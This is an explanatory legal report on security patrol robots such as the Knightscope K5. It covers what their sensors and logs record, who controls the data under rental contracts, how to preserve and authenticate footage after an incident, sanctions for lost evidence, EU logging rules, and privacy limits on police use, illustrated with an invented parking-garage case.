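# Security robots after an incident: evidence, liability and insurance

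## What security robots record and who answers for them

A security robot patrols a site using sensors, without continuous human steering, and sends alerts to people. Landlords, businesses and cities, mostly in the United States, have put these robots in parking garages, shopping malls, airports, offices and apartment complexes. The robots film as they patrol, so their recordings may be the best evidence of what happened in an assault or collision. A robot may also have contributed to the harm, for instance by knocking someone over or sending a guard after the wrong person.

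Few reported judgments concern security robots, so lawyers have to reason from older rules about surveillance cameras, guards, alarm systems and defective machines. How well those rules fit depends on what the robot recorded, what its software inferred from the recording, and which company controlled the relevant part of the system at the time of the incident.

### The Knightscope K5

Knightscope, a Silicon Valley company founded in 2013, makes the best-documented of these machines, an outdoor robot called the K5. *Knightscope K5 robot*, by Donaldson, gives the fullest public description. The K5 is 64.6 inches tall and 44.6 inches long, weighs 420 pounds and travels at up to 3 miles an hour, about walking pace. Its weight matters when it touches someone, as when a Knightscope robot rolled over a toddler's foot at a shopping center in 2016. Any suspects are detained by people, not by the robot.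 The K5 carries no weapon, and the company's chief executive calls arming it a "bright red line".

Four wide-angle cameras near the top of the body film the full circle around the robot, at roughly eye level so that they catch faces. A thermal camera detects heat from sources such as a fire, a recently driven car or a person standing in the dark. The robot also has four microphones, a loudspeaker and strobe lights. Knightscope's data sheet also lists license plate reading and "signal detection", which picks up the identifiers of nearby phones and other wireless devices. Anyone in trouble can press a button on the body to call a phone number that the client has chosen. The robot patrols for two and a half to three hours at a time and then charges for 20 to 30 minutes, so even a robot on duty around the clock leaves gaps in its coverage of a site.

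The K5 steers using six lidar units, which measure distance with laser light, and 13 sonar sensors, which measure it with sound. According to Knightscope's *How To Train Your Security Robot* (2020), a Knightscope employee maps the site's permanent features with the robot's lidar before the first patrol. On patrol, the software locates the robot by matching new readings against the map. Satellite positioning works badly indoors and plays a minor role. The robot's recorded position in a garage is therefore a calculation, normally a good one, and a lawyer who wants to prove that the robot stood at a certain pillar at a certain time may have to explain how the software calculated it.

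People supervise the K5 through a browser page, the Knightscope Security Operations Center. They can watch live video, talk through the loudspeaker, stop the patrol, send the robot elsewhere and download recordings. The K5's listed functions do not include face recognition. Donaldson attributes that function to the K1 Hemisphere, a fixed Knightscope unit that sends alerts to the same page.

### Other robots, and how many there are

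The machine closest in build to the K5 works indoors. Kingson (2023), in *Robots are your new office security guard*, described office robots of the kind Cobalt Robotics makes as five feet tall, moving at three miles an hour and looking for anything from a broken fire alarm to suspicious activity. Boston Dynamics' Spot walks on four legs. According to the company's *Spot Specifications*, it weighs 33.8 kilograms (about 75 pounds) with its battery and reaches 1.6 meters a second, slightly faster than a K5. The company says Spot robots have patrolled more than 70,000 miles at customer sites. Their video and operating data go to cloud storage.

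Undaunted, an Atlanta company, also uses dog-like robots, but a remote pilot drives them, which makes them borderline cases under the definition above. The difference matters legally because when a piloted robot hits someone, a court can examine whether the pilot took enough care. FOX 5 Atlanta's *'It was pretty cool': Robotic dog chases intruder from Castleberry Hills apartments* reported that at one Atlanta complex, a human team first checks the alerts from the building's cameras and sends out the robot only if something looks suspicious.

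Nobody keeps an official count of security robot deployments. Proof News, a nonprofit outlet that investigates the social effects of AI, contacted contract holders and searched news reports, and found at least 21 in the United States since 2015. At least 13 had ended by August 2026. Knightscope had the most contracts and most of the cancellations, according to *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, the 404 Media article that published the findings. San Antonio's airport dropped a Knightscope robot after a one-month test in which it had trouble scanning badges, communicating and finding its way. Salem, Oregon, ran three Daxbot robots in a downtown parking garage for three months. They recorded license plates, photographed cars that broke the parking rules and shared data with police. Complaints about the garage fell sharply, but the city had also installed traffic-calming devices,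 and the police could not tell which had helped.

The figure of 21 is a minimum, and the true number is probably much higher. Undaunted's chief executive told Urbanize Atlanta in 2026 that the company was about to pass 90 robots in Atlanta alone, and its client list includes one landlord with eight properties. Knightscope's *The Autonomous Security Force*, a 2026 sales page, gives a total of 434 clients, but the company also sells fixed cameras and emergency towers and does not say how many of them have a robot.

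Dublin, Ohio, is the best-documented of the failures. A K5 that the city named DubBot began patrolling the Rock Cress Parking Garage on July 25, 2025, and the city ended the program on May 12, 2026. Vugrincic (2026) reported in *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year* that the robot identified no criminal incidents, issued no tickets and helped with no arrests during the program. The city had paid $128,080 for two robots for a year, one of which it never deployed, and expected $60,532 back. A spokeswoman said the technology "did not fully meet our operational needs".

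Zero arrests could mean that the robot was useless or that it scared everyone off. The city cannot say which because it collected no other performance measures, Knutsson reports for Fox News. Courts also have no reason to examine a robot's files if it encounters no incidents.

On May 22, 2026, police in Atlanta answered a call about a suspicious person at an apartment complex and arrested a 15-year-old over car break-ins. They said in a statement to WSB-TV that officers had spoken with the operator of a robotic dog at the scene and confirmed the suspect's identity. The person piloting the robot helped by describing what he or she had seen on a screen, and a defense lawyer would want to question that person.

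### From a detection to a human response

Detection software of this kind compares what a sensor picks up with patterns it has learned from examples. It usually produces a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.62 for "person down" means the image resembles the software's examples of people lying on the ground fairly well. The score can be read as a 62% chance that someone is lying there only if the maker has checked the scores against real outcomes and adjusted them. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, told Proof News that AI decision systems do well in narrow circumstances and can perform "miserably" on situations outside their training data.

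The alert threshold is the score above which the robot reports a detection to a human. Someone has to choose that threshold. If it is too low, guards get so many false alarms that they stop checking them, and if it is too high, real emergencies go unreported.

Knightscope uses "alert threshold" more broadly, for any condition the client wants to be told about. Its *Integrating Robots Into Post Orders* (2021) lists people in a closed area after hours, temperatures above a set level, cars that have overstayed, and plates, phones or faces on a watchlist. For example, if a person is in a closed garage at night, the software detects a human figure, matches the place and time to the client's rule, and sends an alert by console, email or text message. An operator opens the live video, turns on the sound and stops the patrol. The robot plays a recorded message saying that it is filming. If the person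 stays, the operator speaks through the intercom and then calls the police.

By 2026 Knightscope had put more software between the detection and the operator. Its current model has seven levels, and people are involved only from the fourth. Below that, software agents sort the detections and close routine ones without telling anyone, and robots may move closer or issue spoken warnings unprompted. A remote analyst checks the remaining detections, a supervisor decides whether to escalate, and guards and police then respond. Knightscope says 90% of older systems' alerts are noise, which may well be right, and guards who get fewer false alarms will probably take the remaining alerts more seriously. But software that closes nine alerts in ten will sooner or later close a real one, and only the robot's own records will show the mistake.

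### Three kinds of record

The raw recording is video, sound or sensor data before software interprets it. Courts have handled surveillance video for decades, and their main concern is whether the file is unaltered and shows what the party offering it says it shows.

The event log is the robot's time-stamped record of its position, movements, alerts, software version and the commands people gave it. The version matters because an expert who examines the robot a month after an incident may be testing different software from what was running at the time. Donaldson reports that Knightscope sends out updates every two weeks. The company's advertising now promises that every AI decision and every action will be "logged, timestamped, exportable", but a log contains only what the engineers decided to record. Some systems may discard detections that fall below a set threshold, which a victim's lawyer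 would most want to see.

A machine conclusion is something the software infers, such as a face match, a plate number or "person down". It can be wrong even when the underlying video is flawless, so a party who relies on it may have to show both that the software is reliable and that nobody tampered with the file.

A single Knightscope plate alert includes a video clip (raw recording), the time and map position (event log) and the plate number as the software read it (machine conclusion). The watchlist entry behind the alert can also hold the reason a user typed for listing the car, which is a human statement and raises its own legal problems. Lawyers have to separate these parts before they can argue about whether a jury may see the alert.

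Some of a security robot's data may never be recorded. Under *Situational Awareness Cameras* (2023), the New York City Police Department's policy for the robot it tested, the department keeps the robot's video for a limited time, but the robot uses its navigation sensor readings only to avoid objects. The policy does not specify whether anyone stores those readings, which after a collision would be the most direct evidence of whether the robot had detected the person in front of it.

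### Who controls what

Up to five parties may stand behind one robot. The right-hand column gives what each would normally hold, though contracts vary.

| Party | What it controls | Records it is likely to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Site owner (owns or controls the premises) | Whether a robot patrols, and where | Fixed-camera video, visitors' complaints, contracts |
| Guard company (provides security, may rent or run the robot) | Guards' orders and their response to alerts | Incident reports, console downloads |
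| Maker (builds the robot and its software) | Hardware, updates, often the stored data | Video, event logs, software history |
| Remote staff (watch or drive from elsewhere) | Whether an alert leads to a call | Call notes, messages, screen recordings |
| Police | Arrest and investigation | Emergency-call recordings, reports, copies of video |

The division of responsibility varies from site to site. Knightscope's staff can set patrol schedules, alert thresholds and watchlists, and so can the client through the console. If a setting delayed an alert, both companies may have had access to it, and the log is the only way to tell which changed it last. When a police department rents the robot, officers or emergency dispatchers can receive the live feed. An apartment complex that cannot monitor the feed around the clock can pay Knightscope's analysts to do it. Knightscope also keeps ownership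 of its robots and replaces old ones with new ones, which is convenient for the client but complicates inspection of the machine after an accident.

Remote staff may be in another country. FOX 5 Atlanta's *AI-powered crimefighting dog 'Beth' patrols Atlanta apartment complex* described a robot dog in Georgia whose operator was in Bogotá, Colombia. An American court cannot simply order a Colombian citizen living there to come and testify.

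The maker and the guard company can also be one firm. Knightscope bought a guard company, Event Risk, in 2026, and *Knightscope Details K7 Rollout Plans, Security Integration Challenges* (Bosch, 2026) describes its plan to combine robots with traditional guarding. Knightscope now advertises itself to clients as "one accountable entity", though its contracts may accept less responsibility than the slogan suggests.

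### The legal terms

One incident can lead to a criminal case and several civil ones. In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. In a civil case, the person seeking compensation usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, so video that is too weak to convict an attacker can still be enough to win compensation from a garage owner.

Before a jury sees the video, the party offering it must authenticate it by showing that it is what the party says it is. Hearsay is a person's out-of-court statement, offered to prove that the statement is true. A guard's written report is a typical example. Judges exclude hearsay unless an exception applies, mainly because nobody can cross-examine the speaker. A face match is harder to classify because no person made the statement.

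Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care when there is a duty to do so. Anyone in the table above can be liable for it, although police have special protections. Product liability applies to makers and sellers of products that are defective in their design, manufacture or warnings. For some defects, an injured person in most American states does not have to prove that the maker was careless.

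### The garage case

The following incident is invented. The robot in it can do more than a K5, whose listed functions don't include face recognition or fall detection.

A guard company rents a robot from its maker to patrol an owner's parking garage. At 22:14 a man is assaulted there and left on the ground. The robot's software scores "person down" at 0.62, but the alert threshold is 0.70, so no alert goes out until 22:19. With a threshold of 0.60, the guards would have been alerted immediately, but they would also have had more false alarms on other nights.

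The robot knocks over a bystander on its way to the victim, and the bystander breaks a wrist. Its software then matches a face in the video to the wrong man, and a guard relies on the match and detains him for 40 minutes.

| Person | What happened | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Assault victim | Assaulted at 22:14, alert at 22:19 | $600,000 |
| Bystander | Broken wrist in the collision | $120,000 |
| Detained man | Held for 40 minutes on a false match | $80,000 |

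The losses come to $800,000. The video of the assault is a raw recording. The times, route, threshold setting and software version are event log entries, while "person down" and the face match are machine conclusions. The score of 0.62 is both a log entry and a machine conclusion. The log can prove that the software produced the score at 22:14, but not that the score was a sound reading of what the camera recorded.

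## Saving the record and handing it over after an incident

A security robot eventually records over its own video, so the time to save evidence in the garage case starts running on the night of the assault. How long each record is kept and who may ask for it depend first on the rental contract.

### Who owns the data and how long it lasts

Knightscope's *Machine-as-a-Service Subscription Agreement*, a standard rental contract, gives the client ownership of the "Content Data", meaning the audio, video and "other incident reporting data" that the robot captures on the client's premises. Knightscope owns everything else that the robot and its console collect or generate, called the "Machine Data", and the client has no right to see it.

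Raw video is clearly Content Data. Detection scores, position logs and software history look like Machine Data, although a client could argue that the record of an alert is "incident reporting data". If an alert comes five minutes late, a garage owner may therefore own the video but have no contractual right to the data that would explain the delay.

The client can download Content Data for two weeks after the robot records it, after which Knightscope may permanently delete it. Law Insider's *Common use of Content Data Clause in Contracts* collects other versions of the agreement that give the client 30 days to download the data but still let Knightscope delete it after two weeks, so a client who relies on the longer period may find the data gone. Knightscope may also delete all Content Data when the contract ends, unless the two sides agree on a fee to keep it. A site owner who cancels the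 service after an assault could therefore lose the video of it.

According to an undated version of Knightscope's *Privacy Policy*, the company's robots store raw video for at most 30 days before overwriting it. Clips linked to detection alerts stay in cloud storage for the life of the contract, and audit logs containing customer metadata last at least a year. Knightscope's newer *Privacy Policy* (2026) covers only visitors to the company's website and gives no retention period for robot video. A lawyer should ask the company for its current retention period and not count on 30 days.

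### The steps, in order

The deadlines below are based on the shortest retention periods that a robot or a nearby fixed camera is likely to have; no statute sets them.

On the night of the incident, the guard company should take the robot off patrol, because new video can overwrite old video. It should also ask the maker to suspend automatic deletion and software updates for that machine and to leave it where it is, since Knightscope's rental agreement lets the company choose to replace a robot with another of the same type instead of repairing it. Guards should call the maker before switching the robot off, because a shutdown may clear short-term memory. They should not open the robot, as the agreement forbids clients from disassembling the equipment.

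Within a day of the incident, anyone who may have a claim should send a written preservation demand to everyone who may hold data: the site owner, the guard company, the robot's maker, the remote staff's employer and the police. The demand should identify the robot, the place and the time. Rumberger's *What Constitutes Spoliation of Video Evidence?* describes a 2025 Florida appeal in which a shopper's lawyer wrote to Walmart four days after her fall but left out the time. The shopper supplied a time herself, the store saved two hours of video, and the court refused to let the jury hold the missing footage against Walmart.

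The demand should also cover far more than the moment of harm. After a customer fell at an Outback restaurant, the manager saved a 19-second clip of the fall and, when the insurance adjusters asked for more, 27 minutes of footage. LexBlog reports that only about five and a half of those minutes came before the fall. The cameras ran on a seven-day loop, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, and the system had recorded over the rest of that day's footage by the time the customer's letter arrived. In the garage case, a sensible request would cover the robot's whole patrol that evening, which can last up to three hours for a K5, and footage from the fixed cameras for the same period.

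The next step is to export the native files, in the format in which the system stored them, with their time stamps and other embedded data. A week is a reasonable limit for this, since it leaves another week under the Knightscope contract if something goes wrong. A December 2025 filing in the Supreme Court of the State of New York, Kings County, describes a lawsuit over a fall at an Equinox gym, which had kept only a 15-second "video of a video". Such a copy loses the embedded data, and this one also left out what happened before and after the fall.

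Someone should play the exported file from start to finish while the original still exists. K&L Gates' *Essenter v. Cumberland Farms, Inc* (2011) summarizes a case in which a store employee tried to copy the relevant video and failed, and nobody noticed until the system had recorded over it. A console download may be a compressed copy, so the client should also ask the maker for the file stored on the robot. Knightscope's agreement allows the company to help with "forensics analysis" at the client's request.

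The person who exports a file should compute its hash immediately, before anyone opens or converts it. A common method, SHA-256, produces a 64-character code that changes completely if a single pixel in the file changes. If the same calculation gives the same result a year later, the file has not changed in between. A hash cannot detect changes made before it was computed, so if it is made on day 12, the other side can question what happened to the file during those twelve days. The console copy and the robot's original need separate hashes, because compression changes the code even when the pictures look identical. A hash also allows someone to vouch for a copy in court with a written certificate.

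The custody record begins with the export and should list the exporter's name, the robot's serial number, the date, the method, the file names, the hashes and every later handover. One copy goes into write-protected storage, and everybody works from duplicates. The exporter should also compare the robot's clock with a reliable time source and write down the difference. The victim's claim in the garage case depends on a five-minute delay. If the robot's clock were two minutes fast and a guard's arrival were timed on a phone, the response would look two minutes quicker than it was.

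### What to save besides the video

A demand for "all footage" would miss most of what an expert needs. The records below should go into it by name.

| Record | What it could settle in the garage case |
|---|---|
| Event log | Where the robot was at 22:14, and how fast it was moving when it hit the bystander |
| Scores below the alert threshold | Whether "person down" stayed at 0.62 for five minutes or rose and fell |
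| Threshold settings, with their history | Who chose 0.70, and when |
| Software and map versions | Whether a later test uses the same software and the same map of the garage |
| Remote console actions | Whether an operator opened the live video, steered the robot or dismissed a detection |
| Call-button audio | Whether anyone pressed the button for help, and what that person said |
| Watchlist entry and match result | Which photograph led to the false match |
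| Maintenance records | Whether anyone had reported a faulty sensor or brake |

The system may already have discarded scores below the threshold, and its settings are also easy to lose. A guard company that lowers the threshold to 0.60 the morning after the assault may be acting responsibly, but if the system keeps only the current value, the change erases the evidence of the old setting. Saving dated screenshots of every settings page before anyone changes them takes a few minutes and preserves that evidence.

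### If the first demand arrives on day 35

Suppose the robot in the garage follows the periods in Knightscope's contract and its undated policy, and nobody has downloaded anything. The victim has spent a month in the hospital, and their lawyer first writes on day 35.

| Day | What has happened to the record |
|---|---|
| 0 | Everything that the robot stored still exists |
| 7 | Fixed cameras on a seven-day loop have recorded over the evening |
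| 14 | The client can no longer download the video, and the maker may delete its own copies |
| 30 | The robot has overwritten its raw video |
| 35 | The demand arrives |
| 365 | The maker may begin deleting audit logs |

The demand can still save the audit logs and the alert clips. There should be a clip of the "person down" alert at 22:19, and one of the face match if the system treated the match as an alert. But the assault at 22:14 set off no alert, and the collision may not have either. The video of both is gone unless a clip reaches back far enough. If the maker sends out updates every two weeks, as Knightscope reportedly does, the robot is also running software two versions newer by then.

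The threshold that delayed the alert also determined which video survives, because there is no clip of anything the robot failed to report. That makes it harder to prove that the robot missed something. The detained man keeps most of his evidence, while the assault victim and the bystander lose most of theirs. A letter on day 10 would have saved the robot's video, but not the recordings from fixed cameras on a seven-day loop. On day 20, saving the robot's video would have depended on whether the maker was willing to pull it from the robot.

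### When the duty to preserve begins

In American courts a party must preserve evidence once a lawsuit is pending or reasonably foreseeable. The cases on this point concern fixed cameras, not robots, but the test does not depend on whether the camera moves.

The duty to preserve evidence can begin before anyone sends a letter requesting it. EDRM's *Trust me nothing in the missing video would have helped you* (2024), a commentary from an organization for electronic evidence specialists, quotes a federal court in Maryland to that effect. It also criticizes a decision about a fall in a store, arguing that the store should have expected a claim because its manager had reviewed the surveillance video after the fall.

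The closest parallel to the detained man's case is *Johnson-Estelle v. Meijer, Inc* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Employees at a Meijer supermarket stopped a couple at the self-checkout because the two supposedly resembled shoplifters in a photograph. The next day a security team leader watched the video and wrote a report, but he didn't save the video because he thought a colleague had done so. The system recorded over it after 30 days. Although nobody had threatened to sue, the judge held that Meijer had a duty to keep the video, because the report and the store's preservation policy showed that it should have anticipated a lawsuit.

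Other courts have put more weight on the letter. EDRM's *Felder Part 3 of 4* (2024) discusses a case in which the cameras overwrote video after 14 days and the plaintiff sent the first letter about two months after the incident. The court decided that the duty to preserve the video began with that letter, by which time the video had already been overwritten.

In the garage case, one man was assaulted, a bystander's wrist was broken and the guard company's own guard wrongly detained a third person, so the company would struggle to argue that it expected no claim. The maker may not know that anything happened until someone tells it, and a company that is unlikely to be sued usually has no duty to preserve evidence. The preservation demand to the maker therefore matters more than the others. English procedure requires lawyers to tell their clients to preserve documents, including electronic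 ones due for routine deletion, as soon as litigation is in prospect.

### What a court can do about lost data

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) governs lost electronic data in federal civil cases. All three losses in the garage case exceed $75,000, so each claim could go to federal court if the two sides come from different states. Otherwise the case would normally stay in a state court, under that state's rules.

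When data is lost, a federal judge first asks whether the party should have preserved it, whether the party failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and whether the data cannot be restored or replaced, according to Grimm's (2015) summary of the rule for the Federal Judicial Center. If a guard finds another copy of the garage video on a laptop, the rule no longer applies.

The judge's options depend on the harm and on the party's state of mind. If the loss has prejudiced the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the law journal *Judicature*, lists some that can still be severe, such as treating certain facts as established or barring the careless party from offering evidence on a point. The judge can also let the jury hear how the data was lost.

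A judge may impose the heaviest sanctions only if there is proof that the party that lost the data acted with "intent to deprive" its opponent of it. These sanctions are telling jurors that they may or must assume the data was unfavorable to that party (an adverse inference), dismissing the case, and entering judgment by default. In *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, confirmed that carelessness is not enough and held that the party seeking the sanction need only show that intent was more likely than not.

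Even so, intent is hard to show. Meijer avoided an adverse inference because its employee had only been careless. In *Perez v. Molina* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York found that the defendants had failed to take reasonable steps to keep surveillance video and that the loss had prejudiced the plaintiff, but saw no sign of intent. Outcomes vary, and JD Supra's *New cases bring lessons on video* describes a case about deleted video of a strip search, where the court barred the defendants from presenting any evidence in defense of their conduct during the search.

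An event log also helped the police in *Hoffer*. Richard Hoffer said that police in Yonkers, New York, had used a taser on him twice, and an officer testified that the video of the first use "had somehow been overwritten". The taser's log listed only one use during the arrest, lasting eight seconds. The trial judge doubted that the first video had ever existed and refused the adverse inference, and the appeals court agreed. A robot's log could help a claimant instead. If it lists a recording that nobody can produce, that would largely settle that the recording once existed.

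The rule applies only to parties to the lawsuit, which is a problem when the maker holds the data and the victim has sued only the guard company. According to *Rule 37(e)*, a party with a contractual right to obtain data from someone else has enough control to face sanctions for losing it, and courts have punished a party that lost data because it stopped paying the company that stored it. A Knightscope client would have such a right to the video for two weeks, but not to the Machine Data. A claimant who needs the scores and settings should therefore consider suing the maker too, or subpoena it as soon as the case begins.

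Rule 37(e) does not cover physical objects such as the robot itself. If the maker scraps or repairs the robot before anyone can inspect its brakes, older and often stricter law applies. The Second Circuit has kept its rule that negligent loss of physical evidence can justify an adverse inference. A federal appeals court has upheld the dismissal of a case against General Motors because the plaintiff had failed to keep the car for the company to examine.

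State courts set their own tests for missing evidence. In California, a jury instruction lets jurors decide that evidence was unfavorable to a party if they find that the party intentionally concealed or destroyed it. ACEDS's *Do you have a plan in place to preserve video* quotes this instruction in discussing a case about missing Rite Aid video.

### The logs that EU law requires

Rule 37(e) protects existing data but does not require makers to build robots that keep logs. EU law requires logging for some functions.

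Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Identifying people at a distance by their faces is a high-risk use, where data protection law permits it. The log for such a system must show at least when each use started and ended, which database the software searched, the input that led to a match, and who checked the result. In the garage case, those entries would give the detained man most of what he needs. "Person down" detection is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the victim probably could not rely on Article 12 for the score of 0.62.

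The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) covers the robot as a moving machine. It requires a log of interventions and safety software versions. For control systems that are wholly or partly self-evolving, it also requires a record of safety-related decisions.

| Provision | Who keeps what | Minimum period | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 19 | The maker keeps the automatic logs under its control | Six months | 2 December 2027 |
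| AI Act, Article 26 | The business using the system keeps the logs under its control | Six months | 2 December 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation, software log | The maker enables a log of interventions and safety software versions | Five years after each upload | 20 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation, decision data | The maker provides for a record of safety-related decisions | One year after collection | 20 January 2027 |

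Article 12, like the other two AI Act provisions, was originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones all three to December 2027 for listed uses such as face identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. Because the dates have already moved once, advisers should check the consolidated text.

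The AI Act requires logs to be kept for six months, much longer than Knightscope's two weeks, but the duty does not cover video, and data protection law can shorten the period. The Machinery Regulation has a narrower purpose, requiring records so that a maker can prove compliance when a national authority asks. The bystander could not demand these records under the Regulation, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive gives claimants a separate route to disclosure.

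### The ethical black box

Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, made a more ambitious proposal in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017). They argued that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder to continuously store sensor data and relevant internal states. In 2022, they and their colleagues published a draft standard that specifies records of sensor data, motor activity and control decisions. With such a recorder in the garage robot, an investigator could find out whether the sensors had detected the bystander and what commands the software then sent to the motors.

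The researchers have worked mainly with social robots, such as companions for elderly people. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2021) describes an imagined care robot that fails to call for help after its owner collapses, which is close to the missed alert in the garage. Their research project, RoboTIPS, planned mock accidents with volunteers as witnesses and investigators who would work partly from the recorder's data. These trials would test whether the data helps people reconstruct an accident under controlled conditions, but not how reliably a recorder works over months of patrols or whether a company would hand over data that embarrasses it.

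No maker of security robots appears to have adopted the draft standard. A recorder would sometimes clear the maker, for example by showing that a guard had ignored an alert, but it would also preserve evidence of the maker's mistakes. Makers are therefore unlikely to agree on a common recorder unless clients, insurers or lawmakers insist on one.

### How police get the footage

Police can ask the owner to hand over footage voluntarily, or they can obtain a subpoena or a warrant. A subpoena is a formal order to produce evidence and usually requires no finding of probable cause, while a warrant requires a judge to find probable cause. Some departments now also have live access to footage. The court that decides whether to admit the footage also decides how the Constitution applies to the way police obtained it.

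Two men tried to steal a Serve Robotics food delivery robot in Los Angeles in 2023. 404 Media's *Food Delivery Robots Are Feeding Camera Footage to the LAPD*, based on emails the outlet obtained through a records request, reported that the robot's remote driver voluntarily emailed a video file to the police in March. In July the company uploaded footage in response to a subpoena. Both men were convicted.

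According to 404 Media, Serve sent the March email on its own initiative, while Serve says that police asked for the video before the company deleted it. Either way, the early email probably mattered, because Serve routinely deletes its camera feeds and might have deleted this one before the July subpoena. But the remote driver, who was also a potential witness, sent the video as an email attachment, which is a weak start to a chain of custody. A hash and a short note on how the driver made the file would have strengthened it.

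According to WSB-TV's *DeKalb County Police use security robots to assist in murder investigations* (2026), authorized staff in the Real-Time Crime Center in DeKalb County, Georgia, can open live audio and video from Undaunted's private security robots at apartment complexes during qualifying calls. The police department says it does not monitor the robots continuously and that its audit procedures cover every use. In 95.5 WSB's *Robots join DeKalb County police in crime-fighting efforts* (2026), an Undaunted representative said that when the company calls the police, officers can "see, hear, and speak through the robots".

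Live access can help officers on their way to a scene, but it does not guarantee that anyone keeps a recording. A lawyer would want the video and the crime center's access records, which should show who watched and when. It is unclear who holds the video. WSB-TV reported that the apartment communities own and operate the robots, while 95.5 WSB reported that Undaunted operates them, so a preservation demand should go to both the communities and Undaunted.

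In the county's best-known robot case, police seem to have obtained the useful image through an ordinary request. A drive-by shooting on July 2, 2026 killed a 13-year-old boy and a 45-year-old man. Undaunted's chief executive told 95.5 WSB (*Robot dog helps lead police to arrest metro Atlanta murder suspect*, 2026) that police had asked whether the company had seen anyone matching a description, and that it shared a close-up of a face from one of its robots. WSB-TV's *Police credit assistance of robotic security dogs for murder suspects’ captures* (2026) quotes no one from the department directly, but it reports a police sergeant's statement, relayed by Undaunted, that the company's video had helped. A defense lawyer would ask for the full recording behind the close-up and for the description police gave the company before it searched.

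In January 2026, someone rode a Waymo driverless taxi to a yoga studio in San Francisco, stole an armful of clothes and left in the same car. Police served a search warrant on Waymo in April, but the company had already deleted the video from inside the car, according to Carscoops' *A Thief’s Getaway Waymo Had 29 Cameras Watching*, which drew on reporting by the San Francisco Chronicle. Video from the exterior cameras still existed, but Waymo had blurred the faces for privacy, and the account information it turned over did not lead police to the thief, the Miami Herald reported.

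An earlier request might have saved the cabin video, though Waymo does not say publicly how long it keeps such recordings. Federal law lets police require certain communications and online storage providers to preserve existing records for 90 days while officers seek a warrant. It is doubtful that a robotaxi company or a robot maker counts as such a provider, but officers can always ask, and Serve's video reached the police four months before the company answered the subpoena.

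## Getting the robot's video admitted in court

The defense can ask the judge to suppress the video of the garage assault because someone recorded or obtained it unlawfully. If that fails, the prosecutor still has to authenticate the file before showing it to jurors. No reported American judgment appears to settle either question for a security robot, so the answers come from statutes, rules of evidence and cases about other machines.

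### When a private robot acts for the police

The Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government, not by private companies. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), the Supreme Court let federal prosecutors keep papers that private parties had stolen from a man's office. A guard company that films a client's garage for its own reasons and later gives the video to police has therefore not carried out a government search, even if it broke some other rule in doing so.

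This changes if the company acts as an agent of the police. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), a case about drug tests of railroad workers, the Supreme Court said that whether a private party is a government agent depends on how much the government took part. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, asks whether police knew of and accepted the search, and whether the private party meant to help them or to serve its own ends.

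Serve's emailed video would probably count as private conduct. Live access like DeKalb County's is harder to classify. An officer who opens a feed the robot is already streaming is doing much the same thing as an officer watching a fixed camera. If the officer steers the robot, picks the person it follows or tells the company where to patrol, a defense lawyer can argue that the robot is working for the police. The access records may be the only proof of who gave the commands. When a police department rents the robot, the robot's filming is government action from the start.

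Even government filming needs a warrant only if it counts as a search, and people in a garage open to visitors can expect others to see them. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week of phone location records but said its ruling did not call security cameras into question. A federal appeals court went further in 2021 and ruled against Baltimore's aerial surveillance program, which let police trace people's movements across the city for weeks. One robot in one garage comes nowhere near that kind of tracking, but a fleet that reads license plates at dozens of apartment complexes and gives police the results might.

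Homes have the strongest protection from police searches. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that federal agents conducted a search when they aimed a thermal imager at a house from the street. If police steered a K5, which has a thermal camera, along an apartment building to look for heat behind the walls, *Kyllo* would be the obvious objection. That objection may be weaker now, because the ruling covers devices "not in general public use" and thermal cameras are far more common than in 2001.

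### Sound, faces and consent

A robot's audio can be inadmissible even when its video is lawful. The federal Wiretap Act forbids anyone, including a private company, to intercept a conversation that the speakers reasonably expect to be private, and it bars the recording from evidence in any court. The Act does not cover silent video, because it contains no conversation, so the usual remedy is to play the clip with the sound off.

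The attacker in the garage case could hardly claim that threats he shouted across a public garage were private. Two people talking quietly beside a parked car would have a better argument that their conversation was private. Federal law allows recording a conversation if one party consents, but a robot rolling past is not a party. When a victim presses the call button, the operator who answers becomes a party, so the operator's consent satisfies federal law.

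About a dozen states require everyone's consent to record at least some conversations. Signs and recorded announcements help show that people knew about the recording, but an announcement that the robot is "filming" does not make clear that it is also recording sound.

Whether a recording that broke these laws can be used in court depends on the state. In *McDade v. State* (2014), a 16-year-old girl had secretly recorded her stepfather, and the Florida Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not use the recordings to prove that he had abused her. The legislature later added an exception for children in that position. California also bans secret recording of confidential conversations, but in *People v. Guzman* (2019) its Supreme Court held that a 1982 constitutional amendment had removed the statute's bar on using such recordings in criminal trials. The same recording could therefore be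 admissible in a criminal trial in California but not in Florida. The company that made it could still be sued in either state.

Biometric privacy laws mostly lead to damages rather than suppression of evidence. Illinois requires a private company to give written notice and get a written release before it scans someone's face geometry. A person whose rights the company violated can claim $1,000 for a careless violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. But a clause in the Illinois statute keeps it from affecting the admission of biometric information in court. If the garage were in Chicago, the detained man might be able to sue over the face scan, but he could not use that statute to keep the match out of evidence.

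European courts also tend to separate the two questions. The leading German example is a dashcam case that the Federal Court of Justice decided on May 15, 2018, ten days before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. Two cars had collided while turning left side by side in Magdeburg, and each driver blamed the other. One driver's dashcam had filmed continuously, but the lower courts refused to look at its video.

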